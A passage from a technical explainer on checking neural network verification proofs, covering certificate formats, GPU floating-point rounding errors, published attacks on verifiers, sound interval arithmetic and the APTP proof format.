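| C5 | s1 − s2 ≤ 0 | combine A1 with s2 ≥ 0 | A1 |
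| C6 | s1 − s2 ≤ 0 | unsplit C4 and C5 on A2 and A1 | nothing |

Later lines can use C6 in any leaf. The proof of the whole property ends the same way, with 0 ≥ 1 and no assumptions left. Every line uses only earlier lines, so no proof can be circular.

BICCOS also merges cuts, and rounding justifies that step. For example, it merges s1 + s2 ≤ 1 and s1 − s2 ≤ 0 into s1 ≤ 0. Adding the two cuts and halving the result gives s1 ≤ 1/2, which rounds down to s1 ≤ 0.

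Many of the cuts that solvers generate can only be derived by considering both sides of a branch. Cheung and colleagues handle these by deriving the same cut under each side's assumption and then "unsplitting", which removes the two assumptions. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*, a 2023 paper on one family of such cuts, argues that producing a certificate for each solved problem is more realistic than proving a whole solver correct, because the solver's code is too large and complex.

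The original file format leaves out the last column of the table to save space, and the checker works out the assumptions itself. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) makes the assumptions explicit and proves that a valid certificate implies the stated result. Cheung and colleagues' checker uses exact fractions. They also supply a program that removes unused lines, which would help with the many cuts and bounds that a verifier computes but never needs.

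VIPR checks only the integer program written in the file, as *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) stresses. For neural networks, another program has to confirm that this integer program describes the right network, property and input box. It also has to check the ranges, because if u is too small, the constraint h ≤ u·s would exclude real behaviour of the network.

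However, the ranges in the problem statement can be crude, so plain interval arithmetic is enough to compute them, and a separate checker can easily repeat it. An ordinary line in the file can then establish a better limit z ≤ u, and unsplitting can replace the old h ≤ U·s with h ≤ u·s. If s = 0, the old inequality gives h ≤ 0, and if s = 1, then h ≤ z ≤ u.

### When the answer comes from Gurobi

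α,β-CROWN sometimes leaves a whole problem to an integer-programming solver. Ladner and colleagues list this among its methods for smaller networks, with hidden ranges from α-CROWN, and note that certain benchmarks require a Gurobi licence. Zhang and colleagues tested the combination on a benchmark of 30 image-classifier properties, where it verified 15. The best entrant in the 2021 competition had verified 11.

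In other cases, the solver computes only the hidden ranges. For some small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues ran Gurobi on 16 CPU threads before the branch and bound and set aside 80% of the time budget for this step. The tighter ranges helped considerably, but each one depends on Gurobi's own search.

The recoverable evidence depends on what Gurobi solved. If it was a linear program, its multipliers convert directly into α and β. The checker can then run its usual backward pass and ignore Gurobi's reported bound.

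If Gurobi solved a mixed-integer program, the multipliers of a single linear program are not enough to check the bound, because it also depends on Gurobi's branches and cuts. Cheung and colleagues observed in 2016 that most solvers don't make these readily available. They added VIPR output to an exact version of SCIP, an academic solver, so one option is to re-solve the problem with that version. But as of 2018 it still lacked many techniques that faster solvers use, including cutting planes, and it could take far longer than Gurobi on a problem that Gurobi solved easily.

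A hidden range can be certified with less work. The statement z ≤ u is a property of the first few layers of the network, so α,β-CROWN can prove it by branch and bound without Gurobi and write a certificate for it. The upper limit it proves doesn't have to match Gurobi's. In the deeper example, both leaves used z3 ≤ 1.1, but their bounds stay positive for any upper limit below 2.1. A verifier that lost the proof of z3 ≤ 1.1 could therefore prove z3 ≤ 2 instead and keep both leaves.

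If no replacement is good enough, the checker has to count every leaf that used the range as still open. If the range was computed at the root, that could be every leaf in the tree.

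## What does GPU rounding do to a computed bound?

The proof that every permitted α and β gives a valid bound assumes exact arithmetic. A GPU rounds nearly every sum and product, so the bound it computes can be slightly higher than the exact bound. If the exact bound is just below zero, the verifier may close a leaf that it should have split.

### Where the errors come from

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. After each operation, the processor normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number it can store. According to NVIDIA's guide for GPU programmers, *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026), two programs can both follow the IEEE 754 standard and still produce different results, because a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions.

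Suppose a leaf's bound is the sum

−16,777,216 − 1 + 16,777,216 + 0.5 = −0.5.

From 16,777,216 (2²⁴) upwards, the only whole numbers that the 32-bit format can store are even. Three ways of adding the terms give three answers:

- From left to right, the first step should give −16,777,217. The processor rounds this to −16,777,216, the −1 disappears, and the result is 0.5.
- In pairs, the −1 and the 0.5 both disappear, and the result is 0.
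- If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is −0.5, which is correct.

A verifier that added from left to right would close this leaf.

Terms this large are rare, but smaller versions of the problem occur throughout a backward pass. To add a thousand products quickly, a GPU divides them among many threads and then combines the partial sums. How it divides them depends on the hardware and the software library. Some programs let each thread add to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change between runs. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the same GPU can return slightly different outputs when it runs the same network twice. A checker therefore can't be relied on to reproduce the verifier's bound digit for digit, and running the verifier again is a weak test of a bound close to zero.

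Processors can also multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once instead of twice. NVIDIA gives a 32-bit example in which the combined operation returns the correct answer, 2⁻⁴⁶, while separate operations return 0. Which version runs depends on the hardware and how the programmer compiled the code.

The matrix units of recent GPUs can trade accuracy for speed. In NVIDIA's TF32 mode, for example, the program still stores 32-bit numbers, but the matrix unit keeps only 11 significant binary digits of each factor before multiplying. PyTorch has settings that allow or forbid this, so the same verifier code can produce bounds of very different accuracy.

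Curved activation functions add another source of error. NVIDIA promises only that its 64-bit sine is within two units in the last digit of the correctly rounded value, and the GPU's result often differs slightly from a CPU library's. A line that should just touch the curve may therefore cross it.

GPUs also set no warning flag when a number becomes too large to store. The result becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. If the verifier keeps only the cases whose bound is at most zero, a case whose bound is NaN fails that test, and the verifier drops it from the stack without a proof.

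### How large the error can be

There is a standard limit on the rounding error of a sum of n products. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, and let S be the sum of the products' absolute values. If no number becomes too large to store, then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)·S.

When n·u is small, the right-hand side is about n·u·S, because each product is rounded at most n times: once in the multiplication and up to n − 1 times in the additions. Each rounding multiplies it by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. This holds for any order of additions, so it also covers a parallel sum whose order is unknown. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds a tiny constant for results very close to zero, which rarely matters here.

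In 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. With n = 1,000 and S = 100, the error can reach

1,000 × 2⁻²⁴ × 100 ≈ 0.006.

If the verifier computes a bound of 0.004 from such a sum, the exact value could be −0.002. Without a tighter limit on the error, a computed margin below 0.006 therefore doesn't prove that the exact value is positive.

| Arithmetic | u | Largest error for n = 1,000 and S = 100 |
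|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2⁻⁵³ | about 0.00000000001 |
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | about 0.006 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 2⁻¹¹ | about 63 |

TF32 falls between the last two rows. Rounding both factors to 11 binary digits can change each product by about 0.1%, so the error can reach roughly 0.1, even if the additions use 32 bits.

The error depends on S, not on the size of the result. A leaf's bound is often a small difference between large terms, because the last step subtracts the effect of the whole input box from the value at its centre. A bound of 0.004 can therefore come from terms whose absolute values add up to 100.

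This limit applies to a single sum, but a backward pass computes many, and the rounded coefficients from one layer are used in the next. The ranges computed for hidden neurons have rounding errors too. If the exact lower end of a neuron's range is −0.0000001 but the verifier computes +0.0000001, it treats an unstable neuron as always on. This changes the neuron's output by at most 0.0000001, but later weights can magnify the difference.

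Actual errors are usually much smaller than the worst case, because upward and downward roundings partly cancel. Yao and colleagues ran four large models on four types of GPU. For transformers, the measured errors of individual operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. If the same ratio held for the sum above, its error would be between 0.000006 and 0.00006.

But branch and bound makes small margins more likely, because the verifier closes a case whether its bound is 0.1 or 0.0000001. Among half a million leaves, some may have margins close to the rounding error, and one false bound invalidates the proof. If the optimiser also keeps the highest bound from 20 steps, it will tend to pick bounds that rounding pushed up.

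### The network on paper and the program that runs

Two different claims can stand behind a "verified" answer:

- **The real-arithmetic claim:** for every real-valued input in the box, the exact value of f, computed with the stored weights, is above zero.
- **The deployment claim:** for every input that a particular program can receive from the box, the number it returns on particular hardware is above zero.

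Branch-and-bound theory concerns the real-arithmetic claim, and rounding inside the verifier can make its proof of that claim wrong. Even if the proof is correct, the deployment claim can be false because the network's own program also rounds. A checker that recomputed every leaf in exact fractions would therefore settle only the real-arithmetic claim.

A bound on the program's error can connect them. Suppose the exact output is never below m, and the program's output never differs from it by more than E. Then the program never returns less than m − E, so the deployment claim holds if m is greater than E. In the worked example, m is 0.1 and E is below a millionth for an ordinary 32-bit program, so the deployment claim holds. A large network needs a proven value for E, which depends on the number format and on how the program computes each layer.

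The deployment claim doesn't imply the real-arithmetic one either. Rounding might make a slightly negative output positive, or the exact function might be negative only between two inputs that the program can represent.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can exploit rounding without changing the network. They trained one classifier on MNIST handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 images, then chose 32 images per dataset that MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had declared robust.

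They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, and used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to changing the classification. Starting from that changed image, they made random pixel changes of at most 0.0000002 and kept those that brought the image closer to being misclassified. They tested five ways of computing a convolution, two on a CPU and three on a GPU. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found an image that the program misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out.

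The Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The error limit above doesn't directly apply to this method because it isn't a plain sum of products. At such small margins, the cause could be the solver's rounding, the network's, or both.

CROWN did better on the digits. It verified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the dimmed ones, because its straight-line bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the limit. Jia and Rinard had to construct a special network to make CROWN verify a false claim. Nearly all the network's neurons were always on, and the last hidden neuron had a bias chosen so that its pre-activation never rose above zero in exact arithmetic. The network compared that neuron's output with a constant of 0.0000001. CROWN verified that the constant was always larger, but rounding made the neuron's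 output larger for some inputs in all five implementations. Every ReLU was stable, so the bounds had no looseness to cover the rounding error.

A fixed safety margin, such as requiring a bound above 0.001 instead of above zero, works only if somebody has shown that the rounding error for that network is smaller than the margin. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker who designs the network can defeat such a margin by multiplying the outputs by ten million, which also enlarges the rounding error.

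*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) attacks the verifier's own arithmetic. In the paper's network, one neuron computes ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The exact answer is 1, but a program using 64-bit floating point gets 0 if it adds the 1 before the two ω terms cancel. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. The solver that MIPVerify uses chooses its own order, and the attack relies on it losing the 1. Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK all gave the wrong answer at every one of the 8,500 parameter settings tried.

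They then used this neuron as a switch for a backdoor in a digit classifier. When the top-left pixel was brighter than 0.05, the network added one to the digit it would otherwise have predicted. The property allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, so every test image had a violation. MIPVerify reported violations for only 4.38% of the images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. Here the claim was false even in real arithmetic, because the backdoor exists there too.

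Such large weights look suspicious, but Zombori and colleagues could spread them over 20 or 50 layers. They also found that randomly changing every weight by up to a billionth of its size stops the two large terms from cancelling. This disables the backdoor about half the time, and in a test where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images. They offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

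*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reverses the attack by hiding the harmful behaviour in the deployed program instead of the exact network. Its classifier behaves as intended in exact arithmetic but swaps its two classes in one particular environment. A verifier that correctly encloses the exact output can't detect the swap, so this type of attack provably misleads even verifiers that handle their own rounding soundly.

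A network could detect whether it is running in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic by computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right, which gives 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits. A neuron that computes this sum could activate a backdoor when the result is 0. A proof about exact arithmetic would not cover the backdoor, because the sum is always 1 in exact arithmetic.

### A correct proof and a wrong program

Murray's experiments separate the two claims most clearly, because the tool under attack was a formally verified certifier that works in exact fractions and so did no rounding. For each image, the certifier takes the predicted class's lead over each other class and subtracts L·ε, the most that lead could shrink within a distance ε of the image. Here L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the lead can change with the input. If every result is positive, the certifier declares the image robust.

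Murray looked for pairs of nearby inputs that a 32-bit program classified differently although the certifier ruled this out. Murray found such pairs for all three image classifiers, stopping at 30 for each. But the distances between paired inputs were about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the distances for the same networks rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. A separate attack in 32-bit arithmetic found no counterexample on ordinary test images with the usual values of ε.

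The result was very different when Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. The two changes cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic, but they leave large errors in 32-bit arithmetic because S grows enormously while the final result stays about the same.

The altered network's accuracy was 98.33%, down from 98.40%, and the certifier marked 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at ε = 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the program classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The true numbers may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

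These results suggest that rounding is a small practical risk for an ordinarily trained 32-bit network from a trusted source, at least with such a conservative certifier. α,β-CROWN's bounds approach the exact minimum as it splits, so they may leave less room for rounding error. If the network's supplier might want to deceive the verifier, an exact proof that ignores the program's rounding offers little protection.

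Murray's own certifier also subtracts from the lead one amount for rounding at the original image and another for rounding at its neighbours. It rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments. The share of certified images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no images. Making the proofs cover the deployed program can therefore eliminate a large share of them.

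### How the competition handles near misses

Rounding makes it difficult for VNN-COMP's organisers to decide when a counterexample counts. In earlier years, they accepted inputs that broke the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this effectively changes the problem, because a property can hold on the original input box but fail on a slightly larger one. One tool could prove the original property, another could submit an input from just outside the box, and both could count as correct.

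In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and limited what the tolerance on outputs can do. They run each submitted input on a CPU with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime:

| Input | Output of the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the constraints exactly | Violates the property exactly | Full points, and every "verified" answer to the problem is wrong |
| Meets the constraints exactly | Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but no effect on "verified" answers |
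| Anything else | Anything else | Incorrect result |

The middle row protects tools that find a real violation so close to the threshold that rounding in the reference program hides it. It also keeps another tool from losing 150 points over such an input when its proof may be correct.

Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise, because the reference run also rounds. In effect, the organisers test the deployment claim for one program, while many tools try to prove the real-arithmetic claim. A correct proof with a margin of 0.0000001 could lose points if the reference program returns a negative number. A false "verified" could also go undetected if the real violation is tiny and the reference run doesn't reveal it. The tolerance of 0.0001 doesn't limit rounding error, since the error in the sum of 1,000 products could be 60 times larger.

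SoundnessBench is unlikely to reveal such errors because its target lead for the wrong class is about 0.01. A verifier whose bounds were too high by 0.00001 would still not verify the benchmark's violated properties.

### What the verifiers offer

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Switching to 64 bits makes each relative rounding error about 500 million times smaller, but every number takes twice the memory, and many GPUs are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic. On an ordinary network, the remaining error would usually be far below any margin that matters. But higher precision doesn't by itself prove a limit on the error, and Zombori and colleagues got wrong answers from solvers that already used 64-bit arithmetic. Verifying in 64 bits also doesn't establish anything about a network that will later run in 32 or 16 bits.

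Few verifiers account for rounding. For networks of the size in these experiments, Murray knows of only one other public tool that does, ERAN, whose GPU component is called GPUPoly. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, and its developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness on CPU". They don't extend that claim to the GPU runs it uses for large networks and for batches of cases.

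## How can a checker do the arithmetic soundly?

Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the verifier can find these multipliers in fast 32-bit arithmetic and round them again before writing them to the certificate. The checker then treats the recorded values as exact. Only its own evaluation of the bound has to be safe, meaning the result must never be higher than the exact value.

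### Which roundings are harmless

In the leaf z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ 0 of the worked example, β = 1 gives the best bound, 0.1. If the certificate contains β = 0.99 instead, the bound is

0.5·0.99 − 0.4 − |1 − 0.99| = 0.085.

Two decimal digits are enough here, so a verifier could save space by storing short multipliers wherever the margin allows. *Solving Cutting Stock Problems via an Extended Ryan-Foster Branching Scheme* (2023) uses whole-number multipliers for a different optimisation problem. This makes the critical calculation exact as long as no number overflows.

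Rounding errors matter more in the evaluation, where they can make the bound invalid. For example, a machine that keeps only two significant digits can't store 0.5·0.99 = 0.495. If it rounds up to 0.50, the final result is 0.09, which is invalid because it is higher than the exact bound. If it rounds down to 0.49, the result is 0.08, which is valid.

Even in the backward pass, many roundings only change the multipliers:

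- For an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient a, rounding a·α to the nearest number gives a result between 0 and a. This is the exact result for a slightly different α.
- For a neuron split to z ≥ 0, rounding a − β never gives more than a. This is the exact result for a slightly different β ≥ 0.
- The checker can round the slope of a chord if it then raises the line until it is at or above ReLU at both ends of the range. ReLU is convex, so the line is also above it in between. In the deeper example, the chord 0.88(z3 + 0.15) could become 0.875·z3 + 0.1375, which lowers the bound on both leaves from 0.04 to 0.0375.

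The checker must still take care when computing the constant and the matrix product that moves the inequality back by one layer. In a plain ReLU network, the outputs of hidden neurons are never negative, so lowering one of their coefficients can only lower the bound. The checker can therefore use any coefficient at or below the exact one. The inputs may be negative, so in the last step the checker needs a lower and an upper limit for each coefficient and must use whichever gives the lower result.

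### Exact fractions

Every finite floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so a checker can read the weights, ranges and multipliers as fractions and calculate without rounding. For β = 99/100, it gets exactly 17/200. The order of the additions and the processor's rounding rules no longer affect the result, so the only arithmetic code the checker's user has to trust is the library that handles large whole numbers.

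The drawback is that the numbers get longer. Each layer multiplies a coefficient by a slope and a weight, which can add 48 binary digits if both are 32-bit numbers. After ten layers, a coefficient can have about 500 digits, or more if the terms differ greatly in size. Exact chords make this worse, because u/(u − l) has a different denominator for each neuron, and adding a thousand such fractions can produce a very large common denominator. Rounding the slopes as above avoids these denominators. The checker can also shorten the coefficients after each layer, provided it always rounds them down.

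Desmartin and colleagues built their checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a theorem prover with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. On two benchmarks, the checker took on average about 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as the original verification and checking. Exact arithmetic can slow other calculations far more, and Murray reports that computing a single set of constants for a CIFAR-10 network with exact fractions took tens of hours.

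### Rounding in a chosen direction

*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) defines rounding down as taking the largest floating-point number that is not above the exact value, and rounding up as taking the smallest that is not below it. If a program rounds every product and every partial sum down, the total can't be higher than the exact sum. This holds for any order of additions, so a GPU's result is safe even if it differs between runs. The program must round up anything it later subtracts.

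Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounding the first down and the second up. To add two intervals, the program adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately. To multiply them, it takes the smallest and the largest of the four products of their limits. A checker needs both limits throughout for activation functions such as tanh, whose outputs can be negative. Keeping both also means the programmer doesn't have to work out the safe rounding direction at each step, which is easy to get wrong.

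Both methods work only if the processor and the compiler keep to the chosen rounding direction. CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, has separate functions for rounding up and down. The code that Murray quotes from the verifier GPUPoly uses them for 32-bit and 64-bit additions, and Murray ran this code on an NVIDIA A10 in 2026. If a processor can only round to the nearest number, a program can still get a safe lower limit by moving the result to the next lower floating-point number.

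### GPUPoly

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) showed that sound arithmetic is practical on a GPU. Its verifier, GPUPoly, runs a backward pass as tight as CROWN's. GPUPoly doesn't split cases or optimise slopes, so each answer comes from one bound on the whole input box. This is close to the work a checker would do for a single leaf, including computing its hidden ranges.

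In GPUPoly, every coefficient is an interval. Standard matrix libraries can't round the two ends in opposite directions, so Müller and colleagues wrote their own matrix multiplication around a custom multiply-and-add operation. GPUPoly also widens each term of a sum by one floating-point step, to cover the rounding errors that occur when the network itself runs. Sound arithmetic doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations.

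They measured these median times per image on an NVIDIA V100 with 16 GB of memory:

| Network | Neurons | Training | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3,010 | ordinary | 9 ms |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 88,000 | ordinary | 266 ms |
| Residual, 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 558,000 | against attacks | 397 s |
| Residual, 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 558,000 | for provable robustness | 17 ms |
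| Residual, 34 layers, CIFAR-10 | 967,000 | for provable robustness | 34.5 ms |

A CPU version of the same method took 271 seconds for the second network. The running times for the two 18-layer networks differ so much because training for provable robustness leaves few unstable neurons. GPUPoly first computes crude ranges with plain intervals, then runs the slow backward pass only for neurons that these ranges leave unstable. A checker can take the same shortcut, because a neuron that a crude range proves stable doesn't need a tighter range.

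A checker should use 64-bit intervals even if the verifier searched in 32 bits. Murray tested 64-bit and 32-bit versions of GPUPoly on five image classifiers. The 64-bit version lost no certificates when it accounted for the network's own rounding, but the 32-bit version proved almost nothing on four of the five networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, the share of images that were both correctly classified and proved robust fell from 41.26% to 0.02%. Murray attributes this to the outward rounding of each operation, which compounds through the layers. On an A10, the 64-bit version averaged between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds per image.

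When interval arithmetic adds terms in one order, the resulting interval contains the exact sum, but not necessarily the result of a program that adds them in another order. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves this with sums like 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 1] when it works from left to right, but a 32-bit floating-point program that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0. GPUPoly's extra widening is meant to cover such differences. A checker needs similar widening only if the certificate makes a claim about the deployed program.

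### Ordinary arithmetic with a proved error bound

A checker can also use a standard matrix library and correct the result afterwards:

1. Compute each coefficient as usual, rounding to the nearest number.
2. Compute S, the sum of the absolute values of the same products. This takes a second matrix multiplication.
3. Subtract the limit on the rounding error of a sum of n products, ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)·S, plus a tiny allowance for results close to zero.

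The checker also computes S and the correction in floating point, so it has to round both up. It then treats the constant the same way.

On the two-digit machine, the relative error u of a single rounding can reach 0.05, so the formula would subtract about 0.14 from a bound of 0.09, and the proof would be lost. In 64-bit arithmetic, it would subtract about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the same leaf.

This method can use the fastest available code, but the user must trust that the code meets the formula's assumptions. The library must compute plain sums of products in the stated precision, without using the Winograd method or silently switching to TF32, and no number may overflow. Murray also warns that some programs replace extremely small numbers with zero, which makes the usual allowance too small.

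64-bit arithmetic with a proved error bound can be far faster than exact fractions. Murray's certifier repeatedly multiplies matrices by their own transposes to limit how sensitive a network can be to changes in its input. For the CIFAR-10 network, this took tens of hours with exact fractions and 19.5 seconds with 64-bit arithmetic. The resulting sensitivity limits differed by at most a few parts in 100 billion. Murray proved the procedure sound in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that runs it is not verified.

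### Repairing a linear programming solver's answer

Multipliers from a linear programming solver usually don't cancel all the variables exactly. In 2004, Neumaier and Shcherbina published a remedy that takes little computation. *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*, by Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, recommends evaluating it with interval arithmetic.

Suppose the linear program minimises c·v subject to Av ≥ b, and every variable vᵢ has a known range from pᵢ to qᵢ. Take any multipliers y ≥ 0 and let r = c − Aᵀy be what fails to cancel. Then

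c·v = y·Av + r·v ≥ y·b + Σ min(rᵢpᵢ, rᵢqᵢ).

The checker replaces any negative multiplier with zero, computes the remainder r and evaluates the right-hand side safely. In the first leaf, the program minimises x − 0.4 subject to x ≥ 0.5 and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. With y = 0.99, r is 0.01 and the bound is 0.495 − 0.01 − 0.4 = 0.085. The last step of the β-CROWN pass applies the same repair to the input variables.

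The repair is mostly one matrix-vector product. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* says it takes on the order of n² operations when all ranges are finite, and *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) describes the method as very fast. The method fails if a variable with a nonzero remainder has no limit on the relevant side. Steffy and Wolter, in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, found missing limits in 31 of their 59 test problems. They developed an alternative that restores the cancellation exactly and then shifts the multipliers until none is negative.

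A neural network verifier already has a range for every neuron, so the simple repair always gives a finite bound. The checker must confirm those ranges first, and wider ranges loosen the repaired bound more. The method is most useful when a solver has combined constraints, such as cuts, that the ordinary backward pass doesn't handle.

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact mode of SCIP that uses such safe bounds throughout. It calls an exact linear programming solver only when faster methods fail or when the extra accuracy is likely to help. The only cutting planes it can generate so far are Gomory mixed-integer cuts. Of 350 benchmark runs that at least one version finished within two hours, the exact mode finished 161 and ordinary SCIP finished 342. The exact mode was about ten times slower than ordinary SCIP, but only three to four times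 slower than a version with the same features and ordinary arithmetic. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from lacking techniques that nobody has yet made exact.

Even a short published formula can be wrong. Guilbeau and colleagues found sign errors in the 2004 paper, which more than 30 publications had cited without reporting them. On a small problem whose minimum is −18,000, the printed formula gave a supposedly rigorous lower bound of about −3,023, which is above the minimum and therefore invalid. The corrected formula gives about −18,963. They noticed the errors only because their software kept producing contradictions. Developers of a checker should at least compare its results with exact fractions on small problems, and preferably prove its code correct, as Desmartin and colleagues did.

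### Agreement within a tolerance is not a proof

A simpler checker could accept a wrong bound if it only recomputed each bound in ordinary arithmetic and checked that the result was within 0.0001 of the verifier's. Both programs could lose the same small term while adding up a sum and get the same result, which would be too high.

Yao and colleagues use tolerances for a different purpose, to check whether a cloud provider ran the agreed model. Their system has a proved worst-case limit on the rounding error of each operation, and another limit based on measurements on several GPUs. The measured limits are better at detecting tampering, since none of the attacks they tested passed them, while up to 2.4% passed the proved limits. But measurements can't rule out a larger error on an untested input, so a checker can subtract only the proved limits.

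An optimisation solver's feasibility tolerance has a similar weakness. The solver treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is within a fixed tolerance, but the effect on the bound also depends on the variables' ranges. If a coefficient that should cancel to zero is left at 0.000001 and its variable can reach a million, the bound can be wrong by 1. The safe dual bound accounts for this error by subtracting it.

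Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, note that commercial solvers also stop by default while a relative gap of 0.0001% to 0.01% remains between their best solution and their bound. A status of "optimal" or "infeasible" is therefore evidence that a proof probably exists. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) likewise uses a solver to find candidate answers, but relies only on exact checks with whole numbers to establish them.

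### Leaves with too little margin

The checker's safe bound for a leaf will sometimes be zero or negative. The exact bound may still be positive, because interval arithmetic and error bounds overestimate the rounding error. The checker can therefore run a fast method on every leaf and use exact fractions only for those that fail.

Hoen and Gleixner used a similar sequence to recheck the leaves of SCIP's ordinary floating-point searches. They tried a safe dual bound first, then several ways of recovering an exact solution from the approximate one, and solved the linear program exactly as a last resort. In almost all cases, every decision SCIP made was correct. The errors occurred on numerically difficult problems and typically affected fewer than ten leaves. A verifier that searches in 32 bits may leave more errors to repair.

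If the exact bound is also too low, the recorded multipliers don't prove the leaf and the verifier has to improve the certificate. Suppose the verifier stopped at β = 0.93 in the first leaf, where the exact bound is −0.005, and closed the leaf because of a rounding error. A few more optimiser steps in 64-bit arithmetic might reach β = 0.95, which gives a bound of 0.025. This takes little computation because it changes only one leaf.

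Re-optimising can't help if even the best multipliers give a negative bound. The verifier then has to split the leaf again and prove both halves, while the rest of the tree stays as it is. Once it has fixed every ReLU as on or off, an exact linear programming solver finds either multipliers that prove the property on that leaf or an input that violates it in real arithmetic.

Smaller margins also require more precise multipliers. If the property were f > 0.0999999, β = 1 would still prove it in the first leaf, but β = 0.9999999 would give a bound of 0.09999985, which is too low. The property f > 0.1 is false because f(0.5) is exactly 0.1, so no amount of precision would prove it.

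The verifier can avoid most repairs by closing a leaf only when its computed bound exceeds a threshold such as 0.00001. Nobody has to prove this threshold is large enough, because the checker tests every leaf anyway. Raising the threshold reduces repairs but leads to more splits. If time runs out before the verifier repairs a leaf, that leaf stays open and the checker rejects the certificate.

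## Which proof formats exist for these verifiers, and what do they check?

To recompute α,β-CROWN's bounds, a checker needs the tree of splits and, for every leaf, the α and β values and the ranges of the hidden neurons. Three existing formats can hold part of this. Activation pattern tree proofs (APTP) record the tree but no α or β values, so the checker has to prove each leaf again. The other two formats come from TorchLean, a framework for the proof assistant Lean. Its leaf file gives bounds that Lean accepts without checking, and its per-node file lets Lean recompute the bounds for a single case. Neither file contains a tree or any β values.

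### The APTP format

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) builds on the fact that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Marabou and several other verifiers all split neurons by sign and close a case once they can show that it contains no violation. An APTP file records only the signs that define each closed case, which all these tools already store. Duong and colleagues changed α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to save these signs whenever they close a case.

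The syntax resembles SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic solvers. If the verifier splits the worked example on z1, the file looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-pwl N_1 ReLU)
(declare-pwl N_2 ReLU)
(assert (>= X_0 -1))
(assert (<= X_0 1))
(assert (<= Y_0 0))
(assert (or
  (and (>= N_1 0))
  (and (< N_1 0))))
```

X_0 is the input, Y_0 is the output, and N_1 and N_2 are the two neurons. The condition Y_0 ≤ 0 is the violation the proof has to rule out. The last assertion lists the leaves. Each "and" contains the signs on the path from the root to one leaf, so a leaf five levels down has five entries.

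A leaf near the root covers many combinations of signs. In the paper's example, a network has four hidden neurons and the verifier splits the fourth one first. It closes the "off" side immediately, so one leaf with a single sign covers all eight sign combinations of the other three neurons. The "on" side needs two more splits, which gives four leaves in total.

The proof file contains no weights, because the checker reads them from the network file. It also omits the α and β values, the hidden-neuron ranges and any cuts. Leaving these out keeps the file short and lets very different verifiers write the same format, but the file doesn't show why a leaf contains no violation.

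### How the checker tests a leaf

The checker, APTPchecker, works in four steps:

1. It tests that the sign patterns form a proper tree, in which every split has both an "on" and an "off" side. If they don't, it stops with an error.
2. It builds a mixed-integer program that describes the network, the input box and the violation.
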